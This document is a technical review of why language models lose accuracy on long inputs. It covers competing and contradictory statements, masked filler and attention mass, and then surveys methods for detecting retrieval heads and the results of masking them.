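This may be why Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, recovered only part of the lost accuracy. They gave two small models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20 passages of about 50 words each. Phi-2's answer exactly matched the accepted one 52.5% of the time with the right passage alone and 24.5% of the time with 19 hard passages added. Replacing 15 of the 19 with weaker passages of the same length raised this to 30.5%. The four remaining hard passages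 made up about a fifth of the filler, well above the 10% that caused most of the accuracy loss in Gao and colleagues' tests, although the extra length may also have contributed to the remaining loss. Qwen gained 4.5 points, which could be chance, and the gain disappeared with 80-word passages.

Stronger models also lose some accuracy when competing statements share the evidence's format. Ghaffari and colleagues gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and asked questions such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon. When every record had the form "X's castle is Y", Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 100% to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's from 100% to 96.7%. With records about people who shared the surname, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 scored 98.3%. The samples were small, and only Claude's drop was statistically significant. GPT-4.1 always cited the correct record, even when it gave the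 wrong castle, so its few errors came after it had located the evidence.

### Contradictions without a right answer

The steepest declines occur when competing statements repeat the evidence with a different value. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a sentence containing a secret code among 50 others and asked Gemma 3 4B for the code. They replaced some of the 50 with decoys that differed from that sentence only in the code number. The last row of the table shows how often a random choice among the stated codes would be right.

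| Decoys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's accuracy (%) | 100 | 67 | 33 | 40 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random choice (%) | 100 | 50 | 33 | 25 | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

With only 15 trials per condition, it is hard to tell whether the two rows really differ. The prompt doesn't mark any code as correct, so even a model that found every code would have to guess. When the decoys had a different label, such as "backup code", Gemma's accuracy stayed at 100%. These results show what happens when an input contradicts itself, as real documents sometimes do, but they are not evidence that the model failed to find a code.

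### Filler hidden from attention

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that competing statements are not the only cause of failure. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, they put the information needed for a task at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. They tested recitation separately, so the recitation result shows that the model could copy the evidence on request, but not that it attended to the evidence properly while solving the problem.

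They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version. They left the position numbers of the remaining tokens unchanged, so 30,000 positions separated the evidence from the question.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler (%) | 30,000 masked tokens (%) | Mistral 7B, no filler (%) | 30,000 masked tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
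| School maths (GSM8K) | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

The model can't attend to masked text, so the filler did not cause these losses by competing for attention. In the addition task, the model must pick three values out of 50 similar lines, so the other lines do compete with the ones it needs, but their number was the same with and without filler.

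In another test, Du and colleagues put 30,000 visible whitespace tokens before the evidence and the question directly after it. This kept the distance between evidence and question constant, but accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

### The same filler left visible

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026; not the lead author of *Lost in the Middle*) disputes that masked filler measures the effect of length. With RoPE, the attention score between two tokens depends on their distance. Masking leaves the evidence thousands of positions away with nothing visible in between, whereas a gap of that size in ordinary training text always contains visible tokens. The losses may come from this unfamiliar gap rather than from the number of tokens.

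To check this, Liu tested five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." Each input surrounded the statement with neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same text masked, or competing statements in the same format. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B include accuracy and the median drop in the probability of the right code, compared with an input without filler.

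| Text around the evidence | Accuracy | Drop in probability at 32K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 0.96–0.99 at 32K | less than 1% |
| Neutral, masked | 0.48–0.54 at 32K | to about a third |
| Competing statements | 0.11–0.21 at 8K–32K | to less than a hundredth |

The filler and positions were the same in the first two rows, so the masking itself caused most of the loss. Three of the other models also handled neutral text almost perfectly, though Liu tested them on it only up to 4,000 tokens. OLMo 2 1B lost some accuracy at 2,000 tokens. Masking harmed the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, much less.

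The low accuracy in the last row is weaker evidence about retrieval. Liu drew the subject of each competing statement at random from 51 nouns, so some statements also gave a code for the river. Inputs of 32K tokens contained about 50 of these on average, and the model had no way to tell which code was right, as with Ghaffari and colleagues' decoys. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens without such a contradiction, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00, so statements that only shared the format barely reduced accuracy. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, so Liu could not measure the effect of format alone at those lengths. The fixed-length tests with real passages and RULER's multi-key needles are better evidence about competing statements that a careful reader could rule out.

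### Attention mass as a predictor

Liu also measured how much attention reached the evidence in each trial. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence when there was no filler, then averaged their attention on it from the last token of the question to get the attention mass on the evidence, $a^*$. Across 126,473 trials with inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens, $\log(1/a^*)$ explained 35 to 58% of the variance in the loss (the drop in the log-probability of the right code), depending on the model, while the logarithm of input length explained 2 to 8%.

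The lengths in this comparison differ by a factor of only four, which limits how much length could explain. But in a second comparison from 8K to 32K tokens, attention mass explained about a third of the variance in two models, and length only 2 or 3%. The number of contradictions added almost nothing to the prediction once $a^*$ was known. This suggests that contradictions cause failures by drawing attention away, or at least that their effect is reflected in attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until $a^*$ fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value without filler, and then rose steeply.

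In inputs without contradictions, attention mass explained only 2 to 10% of the variance, though there was little loss to explain. Liu did not change the attention to see whether the answer changed with it, so attention on the evidence could be low because the model had already settled on another code in an earlier layer. All of the retrieval results come from one artificial task and from models far smaller than those most people use. Still, the measurement needs only one pass through an open model, so it is a quick first check when retrieval fails.

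### Shortening an input without losing the evidence

If long inputs hurt performance, removing text should help if the evidence stays. Arjmandi compared two ways of cutting an input to a quarter of its length. One removed the middle, whatever it contained. The other, distractor-aware truncation, first identified the text needed for the answer and removed only the rest. The scores below are for BABILong's reasoning problems.

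| Model | Full input (%) | Middle removed (%) | Needed text kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6 | 5.8 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7 | 28.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1 | 30.8 | 95.0 |

Removing the middle of the input made every model much worse because it usually removed the facts too. Shortening inputs this way could make longer contexts appear to help. When the facts were kept, the two weaker models improved significantly, while the two stronger ones barely changed.

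In the repeated-request test, MRCR, Arjmandi shortened the input by removing only unrelated turns, keeping all the identical requests and their replies. Sonnet lost 11 points, perhaps because it needed some of the surrounding conversation, and the changes for Opus and Haiku were not significant. One would expect no significant improvement if competing replies cause most of the errors. In GraphWalks, removing many lines in the same format as the evidence did not significantly change any model's score. Those lines name different nodes, so a model can rule them out by exact match, as with the format-only competitors in Liu's short inputs.

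Gao and colleagues were less favourable about removing competitors. They report that filtering out passages helped mainly by shortening the input, and that removing hard passages made a substantial difference only when almost none were left. But if the share of hard passages stays the same, a shorter input also contains fewer of them, and the softmax depends on their number, so length may not have been harmful in itself.

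### Retrieval and reasoning

For literal retrieval, visible neutral text does little harm at the lengths these studies tested, and McKinnon's test of Gemini 2.5 Flash extends this to nearly a million tokens. The evidence is less clear for tasks where the model has to use the fact, not just retrieve it. On the multiple-choice questions, Liu's Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was visible neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked, and 36.0% when it was visible whitespace. Whitespace is evidently not neutral for this model, which weakens Du and colleagues' test with the evidence next to the question. But Liu did not test visible neutral text on these questions beyond 4,096 tokens, so the gap in positions may not explain all the losses at 30,000.

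Du and colleagues' remedy also suggests that retrieval isn't the only problem. They asked the model to recite the relevant information, then to solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only what it had recited. On maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could evidently find the information in the long input and use it to solve most of the problems, but it often failed when it had to do both in one prompt. The new prompt removed the essays, the length and the distance together, so the improvement doesn't show which of them had interfered.

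Larger models seem less affected. With 30,000 whitespace tokens in the input, GPT-4o lost no accuracy on the addition task and 7 points on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 did better on school maths than it did without the whitespace. Reciting first raised GPT-4o's scores on RULER's question-answering tasks by at most 4 points. BABILong uses ordinary prose as filler, and some of its answers require several facts. Weaker models' gains on it suggest that text can interfere with reasoning even when it contains no closely competing statements.

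## Retrieval heads: how they are found and what their removal does

Liu selected attention heads to watch by how much attention they gave the evidence. Wu and colleagues, who introduced the term "retrieval head", used a stricter criterion that requires a head to attend to a word in the needle as the model writes that word. They wanted to know how attention behaves when a model finds a needle and when it misses one. Because induction heads copy text, they expected to find heads that specialise in copying requested information. They concluded that the activity of these heads explains whether an answer is faithful to the input or invented, but their removal experiments alone cannot support a claim that broad.

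### The retrieval score

The method follows each head while the model writes its answer, one token at a time. Let $w$ be the token that the model is generating, $k$ the needle, $x_j$ the input token at position $j$, and $a_j$ the head's attention weight on that token. The head copies $w$ if two conditions hold:

1. $w$ is one of the needle's tokens.
2. The position with the largest weight, $j = \arg\max a$, lies inside the needle, and the token there is $w$ itself ($x_j = w$).

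If $g_h$ is the set of needle tokens that head $h$ copies in this way, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", with one token per word, and the model repeats it perfectly. One of its heads might behave like this:

| Token the model writes | Token the head attends to most | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | yes |
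| a | "a" in the needle | yes |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | yes |
| in | first token of the input | no |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | yes |
| Park | "Dolores" in the needle | no |
| on | "on" in an essay | no |
| a | "a" in the needle | yes |
| sunny | "sunny" in the needle | yes |
| day | first token of the input | no |

The head copied six of the ten tokens, so its score is 0.6. When the model wrote "Park", the head attended to the word before "Park" in the needle, which doesn't count. When the model wrote "on", the head attended to an "on" outside the needle, which doesn't count either.

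Only the token with the largest attention weight counts. A weight of 0.2 on the right token is enough if no other token has more, but 0.45 is not enough if the first token of the input has 0.50. The score also ignores what the head writes to the residual stream, an omission that some later detection methods try to correct.

A head can score high only when the model answers correctly. If the model writes "Golden Gate Bridge" instead, no head gets credit for those words, regardless of where it attends, because none of them is in the needle.

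### The detection run

For each model, Wu and colleagues prepared three needles, each with its own question and an unrelated haystack, and checked by hand that the model could not answer from memory. They tested each needle at 20 input lengths between 1K and 50K tokens and at ten depths from the start of the input to the end, for a total of 600 trials per model. They averaged each head's score over the trials and classified heads with an average above 0.1 as retrieval heads.

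The ranking of the top heads fluctuated over the first trials and then stabilised. In Mistral 7B, using 100 needles instead of 10 did not change which heads the method found. In their code repository, *Retrieval Head* (nightdessert, 2024), the researchers advise people without large graphics cards to stop at 5,000 tokens, because a few samples are enough to identify some of the strongest heads.

Researchers have to choose the threshold because there is no natural boundary. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar run of 600 trials on Llama 3.1 8B, with haystacks of up to 5,000 tokens, but uses a threshold of 0.5. Wu and colleagues' results show how much the threshold matters. They tested 11 models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), and the ranges below cover all 11.

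| Average retrieval score | Share of a model's heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45–73% |
| above 0, up to 0.1 | 25–52% |
| above 0.1 | 3–6% |
| above 0.5 (included in the row above) | 0.1–0.8% |

Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 7B with further training on long inputs, has 1,024 heads. About 3% of them, or roughly 33, pass the 0.1 threshold. The repository lists scores for the ten strongest, which fall from 0.94 and 0.92 for the top two to 0.40 for the tenth. Six heads, or 0.6% of the total, score above 0.5. This agrees with the conference version of the paper, in which the share above 0.5 is under 1% in every model. In the first version, from April 2024, the figure was under 5%.

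### Heads that copy fragments

A head can reach an average score of 0.1 by copying a tenth of the needle's tokens in every trial, or by copying the whole needle in a tenth of the trials and nothing in the rest. To separate these cases, Wu and colleagues also measured activation frequency, the share of trials in which a head copies at least one token. It would be 100% for the first head and 10% for the second.

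The 12 strongest retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and the 36 strongest in Yi-6B-200K were active in every trial. The other retrieval heads copied only in some contexts. The trials covered many context lengths and needle depths, but they used only three needles (the facts to be retrieved).

A head that is active in every trial may still copy only part of the needle. Llama's tenth-strongest head copied something in every trial, but its score of 0.40 means it copied fewer than half of the needle's tokens on average. Some heads were active across the whole sandwich sentence, while others copied only a phrase such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores Park". The model's answer therefore combines what several heads copy.

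### Masking the heads

To test whether models depend on these heads, Wu and colleagues ranked them by score and masked them from the top down. They used needle tests that had not been used to detect the heads, and masked the same number of random heads for comparison. In Llama-2-7B-80K, accuracy was 63.6% with the top 20 heads masked and 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. With about 50 of the top heads masked, or 5% of all heads, Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral 8x7B all scored below 50. Bayram found the same contrast between retrieval heads and random heads in two newer models.

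Masking 20 heads in Llama removes more than half of those above the threshold, including all of the strongest, so the weaker heads that remain are evidently enough to retrieve many needles. Masking 50 also removes about 17 heads below the threshold. The point at which accuracy drops below 50% therefore doesn't measure how many retrieval heads a model needs.

The errors appeared in a consistent order. Answers typically became incomplete once the researchers had masked the heads with scores above 0.4, which in Llama are the nine or ten strongest. The model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park, as one would expect if the remaining heads each copy only a fragment. As the researchers masked more heads, invented answers became more common, until the model said, for example, that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to visit the Golden Gate Bridge. By then nothing from the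 needle was reaching the output, and the model was answering from its general knowledge of the city.

Random heads are a fairly weak comparison. Llama's ten strongest retrieval heads all lie between layers 6 and 21, while random heads can come from any layer, so disabling any 50 heads in the middle of the network might do similar damage. Masking a head also removes any functions it may have besides retrieval.

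In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed both objections in models that process images as well as text. They selected heads by how much each attended to the evidence, because a model can't copy words from a photograph. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the top 5%, or 58 heads, caused severe failures at every length and depth. Masking 58 random heads from the same layers did less damage, so which layers the heads are in does not explain the whole effect.

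Another experiment blocked only these heads' paths from the evidence to the question and the answer, and let the heads process everything else as usual. Retrieval still dropped substantially. This result is better support than masking whole heads for the claim that the model needs these heads to carry the evidence, and not just for some general purpose.

Masking retrieval heads did much more damage when it applied both while the model read the input and while it wrote the answer than when it applied only during writing. Some retrieval must therefore happen before the first word of the answer, and Wu and colleagues' score does not measure it.

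### Damage to short inputs and to fluency

Retrieval heads also matter when the input is short. Wu and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase a single invented sentence about Crescent Lake in Virelia, whose clear waters heal wounds and reflect the constellations by day. With 100 random heads masked, the model kept the lake's name and nearly all the details. With the top 100 retrieval heads masked, it described a silver waterfall plunging from a plateau instead. Retrieval heads seem to carry details from the input in general, though researchers first looked for them in long inputs.

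According to the researchers, masking these heads harms a model's accuracy but not its command of language. Most of their examples fit this. When they asked what some invented cliffs were famous for, the masked model gave a fluent answer about red flowers used in healing potions, although the text said the cliffs glow crimson at sunset. But when they asked about a desert with glowing sands, the model wrote a barely coherent sentence about gnomes.

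One hundred heads are about a tenth of the attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, and masking that many may do more than stop retrieval. When Li, Wang and colleagues masked 10% of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, the model more often repeated the same phrase until it reached its output limit, which is partly why they chose 5% for their main experiments. Experiments that mask 100 retrieval heads in a small model therefore need a comparison in which 100 random heads are masked. Even if masking the retrieval heads does more damage, some of the difference may have little to do with finding facts.

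### Questions about documents

Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on a task closer to ordinary use. They took paragraphs from news articles too recent for the model to have learned about and had GPT-4 write a question and answer for each. They scored the model's answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Heads masked | F1, top retrieval heads | F1, random heads |
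|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.7 | 55.7 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 56.7 |
| 100 | 32.3 | 55.4 |

Masking the top 100 retrieval heads lowered the score by about two-fifths, while masking random heads made almost no difference. The paper reports reductions of 9.2% and 23.1%, but these are differences in F1 points from the results with random heads masked.

*Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect on longer answers. It used Wu and colleagues' method to find retrieval heads in three Llama 2 chat models. The models wrote paragraph-length answers based on a few Wikipedia documents, and an automatic checker judged whether the documents supported each sentence. The table gives the average faithfulness score.

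| Model | No heads masked | Top 100 retrieval heads masked | 100 non-retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 80.1 | 35.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 80.1 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 86.4 | 51.5 | 88.2 |

The result is most convincing in the largest model. It has 5,120 heads, so 100 heads are only 2% of them, and masking 100 other heads did no harm. General damage is therefore a much less likely explanation than in the 7-billion-parameter model.

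### Reasoning in steps and answers from memory

A model that reasons step by step must repeatedly refer back to the numbers and conditions in the question and to its own earlier steps. Wu and colleagues therefore expected masking retrieval heads to hurt step-by-step answers more than answers that rely on what the model learned in training. They tested Mistral on school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions that mostly test knowledge (MMLU), and questions that require several facts (MuSiQue). They measured accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU, and F1 on MuSiQue.

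| Task and type of answer | No masking | Top 50 masked | Top 100 masked | 50 random masked | 100 random masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, in steps | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, in steps | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue, in steps | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
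| MuSiQue, answer only | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 12.5 |

The MMLU results support the expectation best. When Mistral gave only an answer, masking 100 retrieval heads lowered its score by 3 points, about the same as masking 100 random heads. When it wrote out its reasoning, masking just 50 retrieval heads lowered its score to close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

On GSM8K, the masked model's accuracy with written steps fell almost to zero. In one problem, a customer buys three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes, at $16.50, $22.50 and $42 a pair. The correct total is $243. The masked model used $22 as the price of the pants, left out the shoes, and arrived at $125. It also multiplied $16.50 by three and got $59.10, an arithmetic error rather than a failure to find a number in the question.

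The other rows support the researchers' interpretation less well. Without written steps, Mistral solved only 2.5% of the maths problems even with no heads masked. Its accuracy could hardly fall further, so the lack of a drop is not evidence about memory. On MuSiQue, masking made little difference with written steps, and without them, masking random heads had a slightly larger effect than masking retrieval heads.

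Masking 100 random heads also hurt written reasoning, lowering accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points, compared with 43 points when retrieval heads were masked. Long chains of reasoning may be fragile under any damage, because later steps can repeat an earlier error. When Li, Wang and colleagues masked retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks with images fell by 24.3 points for direct answers and 38.8 points for step-by-step reasoning. They think reasoning depends on going back to the evidence repeatedly, but note that a longer answer also gives the masked model more chances to make a mistake.

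### Failures in intact models

The masking experiments show that several models need retrieval heads for needle-in-a-haystack tests and for questions about documents, but they don't show how often failures of these heads cause an intact model's wrong answers. To find out, researchers have to study errors that models make when no heads are masked.

Wu and colleagues did look at some. They describe three kinds of error on the needle test and what the strongest retrieval heads attended to in each:

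| Error | Example | What the heads attended to |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answer | go to Dolores Park on a sunny day | the needle, except for the words about the sandwich |
| Wrong passage | unrelated text from the haystack | the wrong part of the haystack |
| Invented answer | Golden Gate Bridge | the first tokens of the input |

When the model returns the wrong passage, its retrieval heads are still copying text, so the error must come from whatever directed them to that passage. For example, the query may have been too vague, or another passage may have matched it better. When the heads attend to the first token, there may have been no match because an earlier layer failed to build a query that fits the needle.

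It's also unclear whether the heads' inactivity causes the invented answer. The retrieval score counts a head as copying only when the model writes a word from the needle, so a low score during an invented answer adds almost no information. The attention pattern is better evidence, because a head could attend to the needle while the model wrote something else. But where a head attends also depends on what the model has already written. After "Golden Gate", for example, the next word is "Bridge", which matches nothing in the needle. The heads might therefore attend to the first token because the answer has already gone wrong. Ruling this out would require examining the heads just before the first wrong word.

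Huang, Feng and colleagues sorted 50 unfaithful answers from the intact Llama 2 7B Chat by type and found a pattern similar to that in the masked model. In both, the most common error was an answer partly supported by the documents and partly made up, followed by complete fabrication. They take this as a sign that retrieval heads may explain the intact model's errors too. But a model is likely to fill the gap from memory whenever a fact fails to reach the output, so different causes could easily produce the same mixture of errors.

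In Ghaffari and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 cited the correct record but named the wrong castle, an error that fits none of Wu and colleagues' three kinds. Researchers outside OpenAI can't mask GPT-4.1's heads or observe their attention, so they can't check whether its retrieval heads copied the right name.

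## Other detection methods and how far they agree

Wu and colleagues' retrieval score credits a head only when the token it attends to most is the one the model is writing. This rule finds heads that copy but misses heads that attend to one word and help produce another. Suppose a passage says that Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks which character has been to Paris. A head that attends mostly to "Tower" while the model writes "Yuki" gets no credit, even though it may supply the name. Because "Yuki" comes before "Eiffel Tower", earlier layers can copy the name into the residual stream at the landmark's position. A later head that connects the landmark with Paris can then carry the name to the answer.

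Gema and colleagues found that the top head's average score fell from 0.97 on the ordinary needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa, where the question and needle share few words. They attribute the fall to the scoring rule rather than a change in what the heads do. Part of the fall may come from dividing the number of copied tokens by the needle's length, as Wu and colleagues do, because a NoLiMa answer is just a name. If Gema and colleagues kept that division, a head that copied a one-token name from a 12-token needle would score only 0.08.

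### Attention from the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, rank heads by where they attend from the question, before the model has written anything. Let $q$ be the tokens of the question, $E$ the tokens of the relevant passage, and $A_h(t \to s)$ the weight with which head $h$ attends from token $t$ to token $s$. Then

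$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \sum_{s \in E} A_h(t \to s)$$

A head's score is the attention that the question's tokens place on the relevant passage, averaged over those tokens. If a question has four tokens and they put 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 of a head's attention on the passage, the head scores 0.25. The researchers average this score over a set of examples and call the top heads QRHeads. Each example needs only a label for the relevant passage, so the model doesn't have to answer the question. Seventy questions about long chat histories were enough to identify the heads.

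In Llama 3.1 8B, masking the top 32 QRHeads, about 3% of all heads, made the model fail almost completely on the needle test. Masking the top 32 copy-based heads did much less damage, even though the needle test had been used to find those heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking 16 QRHeads also did more damage than masking 16 copy-based heads, but the difference was smaller with 32 of each.

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, measures how far two such rankings agree by comparing the overlap of their top sets with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 32 from Llama's 1,024 heads would share one head on average, and two random sets of 64 would share four. The QRHeads and the copy-based heads share 8 of the top 32 and 32 of the top 64, which is eight times the overlap expected by chance in both cases.

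The choice of examples doesn't explain the rest of the disagreement. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues repeated their detection on three separate samples of 128 questions, any two of the top-64 lists for Llama shared 51 to 53 heads, or about four-fifths, compared with half for lists from the two different methods.

The two methods differ in the scoring rule and the examples. An experiment to separate the effects of these differences used 16 heads at a time as a search tool, ranking the parts of a chat history by how much attention each part received from the question. The table gives the percentage of relevant parts that ranked in the top five.

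| Heads used for ranking | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Copy-based heads, found on needle tests | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| QRHeads, found on needle tests | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| QRHeads, found on chat histories | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Changing only the scoring rule produced about half of the gain in Llama and nearly three-quarters of it in Qwen. But this test favours QRHeads, because it ranks text by the same quantity that QRscore uses to select heads. The masking results are better evidence that the model relies on these heads.

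The search tool also makes it possible to measure finding a passage separately from using it. On claims about whole books, QRHeads in Llama 3.2 3B put 87.9% of the relevant chapters in the top three, compared with 95.5% in Llama 3.1 70B. When each model judged the claims from the three chapters its heads had selected, the small model scored 24.0% and the large one 76.7%. Most of the small model's errors must therefore have come after its heads had found the right chapters.

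### What each head writes

QRHeads depend on attention alone, so two heads that attend to the same place get the same score even if only one of them writes anything useful. Gema and colleagues account for this with logit-contribution scoring. For each token $y$ of the correct answer, they calculate how much a head raises that token's logit by reading input position $j$:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \, (u_y \cdot W_O v_j)$$

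Here $\alpha_j$, $v_j$ and $W_O$ are the attention weight, value and output matrix from the attention formula, and $u_y$ is the vector that converts the final residual stream into the logit of $y$. In the researchers' Yuki example, the head that attends strongly to "Eiffel Tower" contributes about zero, while the one that attends less but favours "Yuki" contributes 1.3.

Some heads might favour "Yuki" wherever they attend, for example because the name is common. To remove this effect, the method compares the needle with the rest of the input. For a needle of $n$ tokens in an input of $N$, the score at one answer token is

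$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \; - \; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The final score is the average over all answer tokens in trials where the model's output contained more than half of the correct words. The paper gives an invented example with a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token input. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 for an average stretch of 12 tokens. The score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Over 90% of this head's total contribution comes from outside the needle, but the head still scores highly because the needle contributes far more per token.

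The researchers ranked heads on NoLiMa inputs of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, then mean-ablated the top ones in 800 other trials. They scored the output with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the output contains the correct answer's words in the right order. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with no heads ablated.

| How the heads were ranked | Top 5 ablated | Top 50 ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Logit contribution | 0.321 | 0.000 |
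| Same contrast, attention only | – | 0.148 |
| Copy-based score on the needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy-based score on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

With random heads ablated, the score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. The attention-only row is a control that still compares the needle with other text but replaces $\phi_j$ with $\alpha_j$. This control accounts for about half of the gap between 0.292 and zero, so much of the improvement over the copy-based score doesn't depend on what the heads write. The comparison didn't include QRHeads, so it doesn't show which of the two newer methods is better.

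Across six models, taking account of what heads write made the method more reliable, but ablating the heads it selected did not always do more damage. The full method did more damage than the attention-only control in three models and about the same in two. It did less in Gemma-3-27B, where ablating 20 heads left a score of 0.369 with the full method and 0.118 with the control. The full method's formula assumes that a head's output reaches the final layer unchanged, which could have caused this reversal.

 

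Correcting for changes made by later layers closed most of the gap at 50 heads. However, removing the top-ranked heads did less harm with the correction than without it, so the exception remains unexplained.

The main result might seem circular, because the method selects heads that raise the answer's logit, and removing such heads lowers it. As a control, the researchers ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as favouring the answer mainly from outside the needle, and the model's score stayed near normal. This control doesn't fully rule out circularity, because a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit, and removing such a head should do no harm. Results on other tests are more convincing. Ablating the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong,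 while ablating random heads changed it by no more than 0.05.

Other controls tested whether the heads matter for everything the model does, using questions about which country a city belongs to, 100 popular factual questions, and simple sums such as 47 + 23. With the heads ablated, accuracy stayed near normal, so the ablation had not damaged memory or arithmetic in general. However, all of these questions are short, so they don't test whether the heads also do other work that only long inputs require.

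The advantage of the logit-contribution ranking over the copy-based ranking also depends on the task. Ablating the logit-contribution heads impaired ordinary needle retrieval in five of the six models, though less than it impaired performance on NoLiMa, so some of these heads serve both tasks. On MuSiQue, ablating the copy-based heads did more damage than ablating the logit-contribution heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

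Because the formula ignores later layers, it may favour heads near the output. In Qwen3-8B, the top ten heads lie in layers 29 to 34 of 36. Activation patching, which includes the effects of later layers, also placed its top ten mostly in the upper layers, but the two lists shared only two heads. In Gemma-3-12B, they shared three. Patching tests one head at a time and can miss a head if others can take over its work, so the researchers treat their top heads as important collectively and don't assume that each one is essential.

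### Heads found anew at each token

The methods described so far average over many trials and give each model one fixed ranking. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, argue that such a ranking hides which heads are active at a given moment. They apply the copying test separately at each token, so a head counts as active only when it copies the token the model is writing. Their needle presents a random identifier as "the magic word".

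In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at a time, but 238 were active at least once. The researchers report a low overlap between the active heads and the fixed top 20, with a Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.35. The similarity was 0.21 for the top 50 and 0.12 for the top 100. The researchers conclude that even a much larger fixed set leaves out most of the active heads.

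The numbers imply the reverse. Even if all 13 active heads belong to the set of 100, the similarity is only 0.13. Since the two sets together contain at least 100 heads, an average similarity of 0.1236 means they share at least 12.4 heads on average, or 95% of the active ones. The same calculation puts at least 7 of the 13 in the top 20. The other four models give similar results.

| Model | Active heads per token | Active at least once | Minimum share of active heads in the fixed top 100 |
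|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 99% |

The active heads change quickly, with an average similarity of only 0.28 from one token to the next in Llama 3.1 8B, but they come from a pool that the fixed ranking already identifies. Most of the 238 heads must have copied rarely.

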